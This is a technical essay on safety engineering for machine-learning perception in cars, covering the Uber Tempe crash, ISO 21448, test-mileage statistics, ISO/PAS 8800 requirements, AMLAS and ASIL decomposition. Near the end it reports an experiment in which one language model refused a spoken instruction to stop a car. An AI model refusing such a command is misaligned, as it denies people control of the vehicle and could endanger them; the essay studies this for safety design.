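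The Uber crash is good evidence that a system can kill someone while working as designed. It is weaker evidence that perception cannot be specified, although Shahbeigi and Hawkins are right to cite it as a failure of safety requirements. Requiring that an object keep its history when its classification changes is ordinary and testable, and Uber changed its software to do this after the crash. Uber also removed the braking delay and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. The unstable classification is the only one of these problems that a complete set of rules could not have prevented.

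### How ISO 21448 responds

ISO published the first version of ISO 21448 in 2019, the year after the crash. According to ISO's summary, the standard covers functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand a situation, from emergency brakes to fully driverless cars. It excludes cyberattacks, established functions such as airbags, and faults that ISO 26262 already covers. The committee acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different countermeasures.

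When a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, the vehicle behaves hazardously, and someone suffers harm if nobody can prevent it in time. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. The system was not designed to allow for people crossing there, which was an insufficiency of specification, and it kept changing its classification of the person, which was an insufficiency of performance. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, and the committee's examples include a driver who stops paying attention while using a partly automated car.

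The developer sorts driving scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the emergency brake, the four areas could look like this:

| Area | Example | What the team tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | An adult crosses in clear daylight | Confirm by testing and enlarge this area |
| Known, hazardous | A pedestrian stands in front of a low sun | Improve the system or restrict its use |
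| Unknown, hazardous | A person in a carnival costume, whom nobody thought of | Find such cases and show that few remain |
| Unknown, not hazardous | An odd-looking statue that the system handles correctly | Nothing urgent, though tests may reveal it |

Pedestrians crossing the road were a known hazard in Tempe. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered this. Uber needed a process for using the operators' knowledge in the design, not more driving to discover the scenario.

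Under ISO 21448, the developer can deal with a known hazardous scenario by modifying the system, restricting the function, handing control to the driver or discouraging misuse. The emergency brake team could add an infrared camera for low sun, or disable the function in those conditions and warn the driver. The team updates the specification with each change and has to check that the change hasn't created a new hazard. An infrared camera could, for instance, react to warm exhaust gas and cause unwanted braking.

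The developer must also decide how much risk may remain. An acceptance criterion is the level of risk the developer considers reasonable, such as no more than one unwanted full braking in a million hours. A validation target is the amount of evidence needed to argue that the car meets the criterion, such as a number of test hours without unwanted braking. ISO 21448 calls for both, but the developer chooses and justifies the figures. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

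### How much failure-free driving is enough

Suppose that hazardous events happen at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the team needs a test so long that a car with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

| Claim | Exposure needed without an event |
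|---|---|
| The detector reports a false pedestrian in four consecutive images less than once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours |
| The car brakes fully without reason less than once in a million hours | 3 million hours |
| A hazardous event occurs less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the rate ISO 26262 sets for ASIL D hardware failures | 300 million hours |

If one event occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/r hours, and if two occur, it rises to about 6.3/r. A car must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/r hours without an event. If its true rate is a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%.

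The formula assumes that the test hours are independent samples of the driving the car will do later. Uber's route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips add up to as much as 560,000 miles. But the cars repeated the same route, so those miles provide little evidence about how they would perform on other roads. Cars in a fleet also share their software, so if the detector fails to recognise a new kind of delivery robot, every car in the city may have the same problem in the same week.

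Test driving must also be representative. A million hours of driving in dry, sunny weather are almost useless for estimating how often the car will fail in snow. Since the failure rate must stay constant, the software must not change. After an update, the team can count the earlier hours only if it can show that the update didn't make any scenario more dangerous.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher defends the calculation as a best case, arguing that if the evidence would be insufficient even with nothing changing, the safety claim is certainly too optimistic. He and his colleagues have also studied how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence a developer already has from the car's design and earlier tests. This question is more realistic because developers know something about a car before they put it on the road. But the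 answer depends on the strength of the earlier evidence, which the developer must justify separately.

### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

The best-known estimate comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* recounts, they started from the rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

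Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it lies below a limit. To know the rate to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before a car went on sale.

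A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asks why the calculation uses only a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company with 100,000 cars in everyday use has already released them, so those miles can't count as testing before release.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had almost reached the smaller figure. It reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At its recent pace of almost 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. But Kalra and Paddock's threshold requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo's published comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category.

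In that category, Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, or about three instead of 58. That difference is far too large to be explained by chance. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would only just support a claim that Waymo's cars are safer.

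Waymo also reports only seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. The improvement in front-to-rear collisions is smaller, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. Inattentive following drivers could account for many of these, but so could unnecessary braking, and the totals don't separate the two.

A company's figures about itself need an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, checked Waymo's safety record in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, after removing duplicate reports and crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% in Waymo's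 own, longer record.

The IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The researchers also had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. These studies therefore don't support claims about the safety of a competitor with different sensors and a different network.

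Both studies compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways, and its main cities have hardly any snow. Software changes limit the evidence further. At Waymo's recent pace, collecting 275 million miles on one unchanged version would take about 70 weeks. Waymo assesses each release beforehand under its own safety framework and uses the crash data to check the results later. It does not offer its crash record as proof that a new release is safe enough.

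The fleet record is also far too short to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁸ hazardous events per hour. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours, less than 4% of the 300 million required. At the same speed, the death rate of human drivers is about 27 times the hardware figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Driverless cars could therefore be much safer than people long before anyone could show that they meet that figure.

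### Simulation and scenario tests

Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road tests with simulation, scenario testing and pilot projects. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, from an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, describes scenario-based tests as ISO 21448's suggested means of identifying the remaining risk. They can save a great deal of driving because the team doesn't have to wait for rare situations to arise. The total rate of hazardous events is

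r = Σ λᵢ pᵢ + u,

where λᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per hour, pᵢ is the probability that the car handles it badly, and u is the contribution of scenarios that nobody has listed.

Suppose a child runs out between parked cars once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the team wants this scenario to cause no more than one hazardous event in a million hours. The car may then fail in at most one case in 1,000. Showing this on the road would take about 3 million hours, but in a simulator it takes only about 3,000 varied trials without a failure. The simulator result depends on the detector responding to a simulated child as it would to a real one, and on the estimate of once in 1,000 hours being right. If children run out ten times as often, the risk is ten times higher, and the simulated trials can't show that the estimate was wrong.

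Splitting the system into parts has a similar problem. The emergency brake meets its target of one unwanted braking in a million hours only if the radar wrongly confirms at most one in a hundred of the camera's false runs. To demonstrate that, the team needs about 300 false runs, none of them confirmed. If the camera produces one every 10,000 hours, this again takes 3 million hours of driving. The team can save time only by staging false detections, for example with posters and metal signs on a test track, and must then show that the staged detections resemble the ones drivers will meet.

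The Tempe investigation shows how much a simulation can assume. Volvo simulated how the car's standard emergency brake, which Uber had disabled, would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking and barely tested the camera's harder task of recognising a woman with a bicycle at night. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, came closer to testing this on a closed track, using the same car model and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

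Uber also simulated the crash with its revised software. In the simulation, the system recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is useful evidence that the changes fixed the known problem. It is much weaker evidence of how the software would respond to other people in other places, because the engineers already knew exactly what it had to handle in this crash.

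No list of scenarios can remove u, the risk from cases nobody has thought of. Road driving can help estimate how often new cases appear, using a statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The method is based on the number of kinds of event observed exactly once. If a fleet has driven 100,000 hours and met 20 kinds of triggering condition only once each, the estimate is one new kind about every 100,000 / 20 = 5,000 hours. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds will be, and it becomes unreliable when the fleet moves to a different city. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase, under which developers watch for new cases after release and decide whether the function needs to change.

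## Writing requirements for a trained component under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 helps developers find situations that a car handles badly, but they also need requirements for training and testing a network. ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to write these requirements. The process starts with the inputs the network will receive and continues after the car goes on sale.

### How the work is divided

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, according to its introduction. The developer allocates some of the resulting safety requirements to the AI system, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to refine and meet them. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a network's weights, and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies.

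Some AI functions fall outside ISO 21448 but still need ISO/PAS 8800. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance and doesn't have to understand the car's surroundings. Skoglund and colleagues point out that a hand-written program that prepares data for a network stays under ISO 26262, even inside an AI system.

A developer who applies ISO/PAS 8800 only to functions with an ASIL could overlook a hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A trained module checks whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a parallel road for the motorway, the driver may accept the offer to go hands-free and the car may leave its lane. The researchers, at the chip maker Qualcomm, rated severity,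 exposure and controllability at 2 each. The total of 6 gives QM (quality management) rather than an ASIL. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needs further analysis however rare the situation is, because severity and controllability are both above zero. If that analysis finds too much risk, the module needs AI safety requirements despite its QM rating.

The ISO committee acknowledges that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements for the process or the product. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore focuses on how to build an assurance argument for each project and does not set a permitted error rate.

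### The steps

| Step | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Input space | Define the conditions in which the AI system will work and the data it will receive |
| AI safety requirements | Derive them and trace each one to its source, such as a vehicle-level requirement, a critical scenario or a known cause of errors |
| Design measures | Justify the choice of AI technology and argue that the measures against errors are effective |
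| Data | Write requirements for the data sets, trace them to the AI safety requirements and analyse the data for shortcomings |
| Verification and validation | Test the components and the complete AI system, then confirm that it meets its safety requirements inside the larger vehicle system |
| Assurance argument | Link the safety claim to the evidence from the other steps |
| Operation | Monitor the system, respond to unacceptable risks and approve every modified version again before release |

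The steps form a loop. If the network meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the team must report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who can then restrict where the function operates, add a sensor or change the requirement.

Developers can meet most of these duties in several ways. For example, they must justify that the chosen technology can meet the AI safety requirements, but they can decide what evidence to offer. Every test needs a pass/fail criterion, which the developers also set. They choose the test cases using methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262, such as testing at boundary values, so a team that knows the older standard will already know these methods.

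One annex of ISO/PAS 8800 analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another covers identifying software units inside a neural network. Both annexes are informative, which means they offer guidance and contain no binding requirements.

### Requirements for recognising a stop sign

In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example of a camera system that finds traffic signs for an automated vehicle on British roads. Its author, Richard Hawkins of the University of York, is a member of the BSI committee that follows ISO's work on vehicle electronics. The example is a teaching case that makes a single pass through the process, ends at verification, leaves out some of ISO/PAS 8800's requirements and assumes that the developer deals with hardware faults elsewhere.

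In the example, software first cleans up each camera image and can reject one that is too dark or noisy. A network then draws a box around each object and classifies it. Other software then combines the results from successive images, or frames, with other information and decides whether the vehicle should stop.

Hawkins divides the input space into a semantic input space, which covers the roads, weather and other conditions in the ODD, and a syntactic input space, which covers the form of the data, such as image size and resolution. The team refines both as it learns what affects the network.

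The hazard analysis determines how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From this, the team works out how reliably the network must detect each sign, taking into account how many signs the vehicle will pass, how many detections the decision software needs and how far away braking must begin. Hawkins doesn't give the permitted number of misses or the calculation, but arrives at three safety requirements:

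- The network must detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must not report a stop sign where none exists, with a limit of 99% per frame.
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The limit on false detections is ambiguous. Under the original wording, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this could permit a false detection in 99 frames out of 100. Hawkins presumably means that when there is no sign, the network must report one in fewer than 1% of those frames.

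Whether 80 metres is enough also depends on speed. A vehicle that reacts at once and brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 79 km/h. On a British country road with a 60 mph (97 km/h) limit, it would have to brake at 4.5 m/s² or detect the sign earlier.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one that suits machine learning: the network's mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs must be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the network reports. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the software ignores detections below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

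AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr.

A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Mean average precision is the mean of average precision scores, usually over several object classes, several overlap thresholds or both.

A further requirement demands the same score across these conditions:

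| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

### Requirements for the data

The example's data set contains about 52,000 images in 43 classes of traffic sign, all taken on German roads. Hawkins sets five data requirements and describes how the team checks them:

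| Data requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Images must be representative of those from the vehicle's own camera | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| All signs must be ones found on UK roads | The team removes images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trains the people who draw the boxes and checks a random sample |
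| Every sign in the UK regulations must have the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer speed limit signs |
| The data must cover every viable combination of the conditions above | The team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones |

The requirements are stricter than some of the checks. Removing German signs leaves only signs valid in the UK, but it doesn't add missing British signs. Matching the resolution doesn't make German streets look like British ones, where traffic drives on the left and most signs stand on the other side of the road. Merging the wildlife warnings balances the classes, but the network can no longer tell those signs apart, and the requirement was for equal numbers of each sign. An assessor could accept these gaps for a stop sign detector, but the developer would have to explain why they are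 acceptable.

The requirement to cover every combination is the hardest to meet. The table of conditions allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, but each class has only about 1,200 images on average. Covering every combination once for all 43 classes would take more than 74,000 images. Some combinations, such as dense fog with strong glare, may not be viable, but the team would have to list them and justify leaving them out. The team could also generate images, as Hawkins does with mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. It would then have to show that synthetic rain affects the network as real rain does. Hawkins has people check a random sample of the generated images, which can catch those that look wrong to a person but can miss flaws that would mislead a network.

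### Choosing and testing the network

One design measure is to start from a network already trained to perceive the road for an automated truck. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes. The team trains many candidates and keeps those that meet the 0.90 requirement on the internal test data. It then considers what each kind of error would make the vehicle do, selects a candidate with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and logs its reasons.

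The best of many candidates tested on the same images looks better than it is, because part of its lead is luck. Independent verification corrects this by using a separate data set, assembled by people who took no part in development. This set includes additional images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

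Fog is especially difficult for this vehicle's camera, so the team adds increasing amounts of artificial haze until the network fails. The network's score stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins also wants the network to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but does not compare their performance or convert 0.5 into metres of visibility, so it is unclear whether the network meets the requirement in "high" fog. If it doesn't, the team must report the limit, and the vehicle may have to stop operating in fog above a certain density.

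Hawkins adds one piece to the assurance argument at each of five stages. The claim about the data, for example, depends on the five checks, so a reviewer who doubts that German images are good enough knows which part of the argument to challenge.

### Checking the numbers

An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that the network detects stop signs in 95% of frames. Suppose it detects 90% of signs with no false detections and misses the other 10% at any threshold. Precision is then 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and 0 beyond it, so the average precision is 0.90. The network passes but misses twice as many signs as the safety requirement allows. Another network could detect every sign and also score 0.90 if one in ten of its detections were false at every threshold.

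The score is also calculated across all thresholds, but the vehicle uses only one. If the team sets a high threshold to avoid false alarms, the network could miss many signs that it would detect at a lower one. Raising the required score to 0.95 would guarantee only that some threshold reaches 95% detection, possibly with many false alarms.

It also matters that Hawkins applies the score to stop signs alone. If the score were averaged over all 43 classes, a network that recognised every other sign perfectly but no stop signs would score 0.98.

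The position requirement doesn't match the overlap measure either. Suppose a sign 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away appears in the camera image as a square 9.4 pixels wide. If the network draws the box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the overlap is still 0.82, well above the common threshold of 0.5, but software that judges distance from the size of the box would place the sign almost 8 metres too close. If the box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to one side, it doesn't overlap the sign at all, even though the error of 0.8 metres is within the 1.2-metre limit. Hawkins acknowledges that the team must justify the 0.90 threshold against all three safety requirements, including by calculating distances from the images, but the example doesn't include this justification.

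The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how many signs the vehicle will miss. At an assumed 30 frames a second and 50 km/h, the vehicle covers the last 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames. The requirement allows it to miss the sign in about nine of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign in every frame would be practically zero, but the conditions in Hawkins's table last longer than a frame. A damaged sign is damaged in all 173 frames, and fog or a low sun usually persists for the whole approach. A network that detects 19 signs in every frame and a twentieth in none also reaches 95%. If the vehicle passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it could miss five of them entirely.

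A requirement stated per sign would avoid this problem, and the team would then have to count signs rather than frames in its tests. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 5% of signs, the team needs 59 independently chosen signs without a miss. By contrast, 59 frames without a miss make up only two seconds of video and may all show the same sign.

At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% produces a false stop sign every 3.3 seconds on average, or 1,080 an hour. As with the emergency brake, waiting for four detections in a row helps little if the errors cluster. A red advertising board, for example, could cause false detections for as long as it is in view. If each such episode lasts two seconds, 1% of frames amounts to 18 episodes an hour, and the vehicle would need another way to reject them, such as checking its GPS position against a map of known stop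 signs.

Stop signs are also rare, so even a small error rate produces more false reports than true ones. At 50 km/h, 1,000 miles of driving produces about 3.5 million frames. If the route has 100 signs, a network that just meets both requirements would make about 16,000 correct detections and 35,000 false ones, so two-thirds of its reports would be wrong. If nearly every image in a test set contains a sign, a network could score 0.90 on it and do far worse in ordinary driving. This is a good reason to follow Hawkins's warning against balancing verification data in the way that training data is balanced.

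### Estimating a battery's charge

The learned battery estimator that Skoglund and colleagues studied is an easier case for ISO/PAS 8800. Its only inputs are measurements of voltage, current and temperature. A laboratory can measure the battery's true charge, so nobody has to decide what counts as a pedestrian or how much fog hides a sign. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

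The researchers divided the safety measures between the two standards. A simple monitor, developed under ISO 26262, can block the estimator's output when voltage or temperature indicates danger. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the faults that the monitor cannot handle alone, including some stuck or shifted outputs.

The researchers then tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs. Each reading is a 64-bit number between 0 and 1, and they forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1. If bit 11 sticks at 1, for example, a voltage reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, while a reading of 0.8 doesn't change because its bit 11 is already 1. This fault therefore had no effect on a full battery but caused large errors below about 44% charge. A check that rejects values above 1 would catch it, but would miss a fault in a less significant bit that leaves the reading within its normal range.

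Voltage faults disturbed the estimate most. Temperature faults disturbed it least, even when bits stuck at 0, which changed the temperature readings more than the other two inputs. Ranking the faults by how much they distort the inputs would have given the wrong order, so it makes sense to test the trained network itself.

The case study also lacks charging data. The network learned from only six discharge cycles at room temperature, but its worst hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues consider the results illustrative for charging too, because a low estimate at the end of a journey is dangerous when charging begins. That is plausible for a demonstration, but a requirement to cover all operating conditions, like the one for the stop signs, would have exposed the missing charging cycles. The researchers have not yet tested how well the monitor works.

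### AMLAS

The stop sign example closely resembles AMLAS, the York guidance that the SMIRK team used. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a development process with templates for the safety argument. Hawkins's stop sign data requirements use the four AMLAS criteria of relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

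AMLAS has six stages. The developer defines what the component does in the larger system, writes its machine-learning requirements, manages the data, trains the model, verifies it and integrates it. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a template with the evidence. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams the reasoning and evidence behind a claim. For a stop sign detector, the claim "the data are sufficient" might branch into one claim for each of the four criteria. If the developer finds during verification that the network fails in heavy rain, they return to the data stage and revise that part of the argument.

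AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the component, which can come from SACE, a companion York method for complete autonomous systems, or from the automotive standards. It then helps the developer organise the evidence, but offers little help in choosing the numbers. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, the second of whom co-wrote the guidance, acknowledge that neither York method explains in detail how to write good machine-learning safety requirements or judge whether they are sufficient. This lack of detail helps explain why the SMIRK team took its accuracy figure from AMLAS's worked example.

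The original method covers only supervised learning that ends before the component goes into use, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, without labelled examples. Its test case is a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding collisions and spending as little time as possible in unsafe zones.

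A developer can download AMLAS for free and use its templates to structure the argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires, but following AMLAS does not establish conformity with ISO/PAS 8800. The ISO document also covers monitoring and retraining after release, and the tools used to train the model.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Many developers will find this conversion difficult, and according to the framework, it has not been done for level 3 systems, which let the driver stop watching the road. The stop sign example similarly lacks a conversion from the permitted misses per 1,000 miles to the 95% of frames.

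The motorway example by Abbaspour and colleagues shows how easily such numbers can conflict. One requirement is that the module be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one error in ten hours. Another is that it calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, the module makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours at that rate. The 99% limit would then allow 1,800 errors, while the other limit allows one. The two limits agree only if the module makes one classification every six minutes.

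Abbaspour and colleagues propose checking such requirements against a risk target for the vehicle, for example one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening them if tests show too much risk. At 100 km/h, one wrong classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the vehicle would meet the target only if at most one error in 1,000 led to an undesired event. They present their requirements as a proof of concept and don't estimate that share. A manufacturer would need evidence for the share, such as data on how often drivers accept the offer and how often they correct the car in time.

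Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive of the standards they reviewed in its guidance on machine learning risks. They still conclude that no standard fully covers the limitations of neural networks, because these range from slow computation to outputs that nobody can explain.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for specifying what a developer must achieve but not how to verify or quantify it. The paper's tool addresses part of this problem. One language model writes unusual test scenarios based on the system's requirements, another critiques them, and a simulator runs the improved versions. Such a tool can find failures that engineers would not have thought of, but the developer still has to decide how many scenarios are enough.

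The ISO committee has good reasons not to prescribe a universal accuracy figure, but those reasons are less convincing for leaving out a worked example that derives component error rates from vehicle risk. Each developer could adapt such an example.

General-purpose language models pose a different problem because the car maker doesn't train them. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli et al., 2026), by researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines proposals to let such models turn spoken commands into driving actions. A car maker that buys access to a closed model can't choose or inspect its training data, so it would struggle to trace data requirements to safety requirements as ISO/PAS 8800 requires. The researchers also found that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour that fits human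 values and the system's intended purpose. The suggested measures include adversarial testing and specifying values, for example by giving the model written instructions. The researchers note that such instructions remain untested in safety-critical settings.

In one experiment, four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each received 30 spoken commands through an existing research system called Talk2Drive. One model refused an instruction to stop. Response times ranged from less than 0.1 seconds to many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres each second. The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but it used too few commands to show how often. Newer models may respond faster, but a car maker that can't retrain the model would still need a safeguard outside the model to catch a refusal to stop.

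## Placing conventional safeguards around a trained component

A car maker that can't make a trained model reliable enough can put ordinary software around it. The model still performs the function, and a separate monitor blocks or overrides its output when it would be dangerous. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) assigns the learned component's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) to the monitor, so developers can treat the learned component as not safety-related. Before they do, they must find and remove any causes that could disable both parts and any failures that could spread from one part to the other.

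### Splitting an ASIL

Part 9 of ISO 26262 contains the rules for this, under the name ASIL decomposition. A team may replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels:

| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D(D) + QM(D), C(D) + A(D) or B(D) + B(D) |
| C | C(C) + QM(C) or B(C) + A(C) |
| B | B(B) + QM(B) or A(B) + A(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL before the split, which still applies to some later work, such as testing the parts together. *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018) expresses the rules as arithmetic. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the parts' levels must add up to at least the original level.

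Besides having the right sum, the parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, as Schildbach explains. According to *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, a guide by the certification company exida, independence means that neither a failure spreading between parts nor a common cause can violate a safety goal. Freedom from interference is a weaker property that excludes only spreading failures. Two programs on separate processors could be free from interference and still fail together because both use the same wrong map.

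Part 9 of the ISO standard has a separate clause on such dependent failures. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that the two requirements both keep the original ASIL if a team can't allocate them to sufficiently independent parts.

Decomposition also leaves the targets for random hardware failures unchanged. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who helped develop the standard, explain in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that the method concerns systematic failures, such as design and programming errors. They report that some companies apply it in ways that don't fully match its intent. One possible reason is that designers want to reach a high ASIL by combining components that already have lower ones.

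An even split is also cheaper. Parker and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which development costs 10 units at ASIL A, 20 at B, 40 at C and 50 at D. Two parts at B(D) then cost 40, while D(D) plus QM(D) costs 50. For a trained component, however, the even split may be harder to achieve, because the network itself must then meet ASIL B, including the software methods that fit it badly. With D(D) plus QM(D), the conventional part must meet the full ASIL.

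### A radar limit on the emergency brake

The pedestrian detector in the emergency brake example is rated ASIL C for unwanted full braking and ASIL B for missed pedestrians. Suppose the team moves the radar check out of the brake controller and into a separate program, the brake limiter. Unless the radar measures an object in the car's path, the limiter releases the brakes before the car has lost more than 10 km/h, the most that other drivers can cope with. This prevents unwanted full braking whatever the detector outputs. For that safety goal, the team can develop the limiter to ASIL C(C) and the detector to QM(C).

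The detector is still rated ASIL B, because the limiter can only reduce braking and does nothing for a pedestrian the detector misses. To lower that rating to QM, the team would need a second channel that starts braking by itself when the radar finds an obstacle. But a metal sign or a drain cover could then make the car brake for no reason, so the new channel would weaken the protection the limiter provides.

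Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians and the radar misses 2%, independently of each other. If full braking requires both, the car fails to brake for 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9% of pedestrians, which is worse than the detector alone. If either is enough, the car fails to brake for only 0.1%, but every false run from the detector then causes full braking, once in 10,000 hours instead of once in a million, and the radar adds false alarms of its own. This trade-off between missed pedestrians and false braking remains however the ASIL is split between the detector and the radar.

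Parker and colleagues found a similar complication in an electronic braking system. The car lost its rear brakes, a hazard rated ASIL C, only if two batteries failed together. The same two failures could also disable all four brakes, a hazard rated ASIL D, so a way of splitting the safety requirement between the batteries that was sufficient for the first hazard was too weak for the second.

The limiter's C(C) rating gives confidence that the program follows its rule, but a correct program will still allow full braking when a metal sign causes errors in both the radar and the network. The team must address that case under ISO 21448.

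### What a monitor can check

ISO 26262's software part already lists range checks, plausibility checks and external monitoring among its ways of detecting errors. Salay and Czarnecki found that range checks work for trained components without any change. For the pedestrian detector, a monitor could make these checks:

| Check | Example | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | Reject a negative distance | A wrong distance within the normal range |
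| Physical consistency | Reject a pedestrian who moves 3 metres between two images taken 0.05 seconds apart | A statue that the network steadily reports as a person |
| Unfamiliar input | Reject an image unlike the training data | A familiar-looking image that the network gets wrong |
| Second sensor | Compare the reported distance with the radar's | An object that confuses both sensors |
| Safe distance | Brake if the gap ahead is too short for the speed | An object that no sensor or network has reported |

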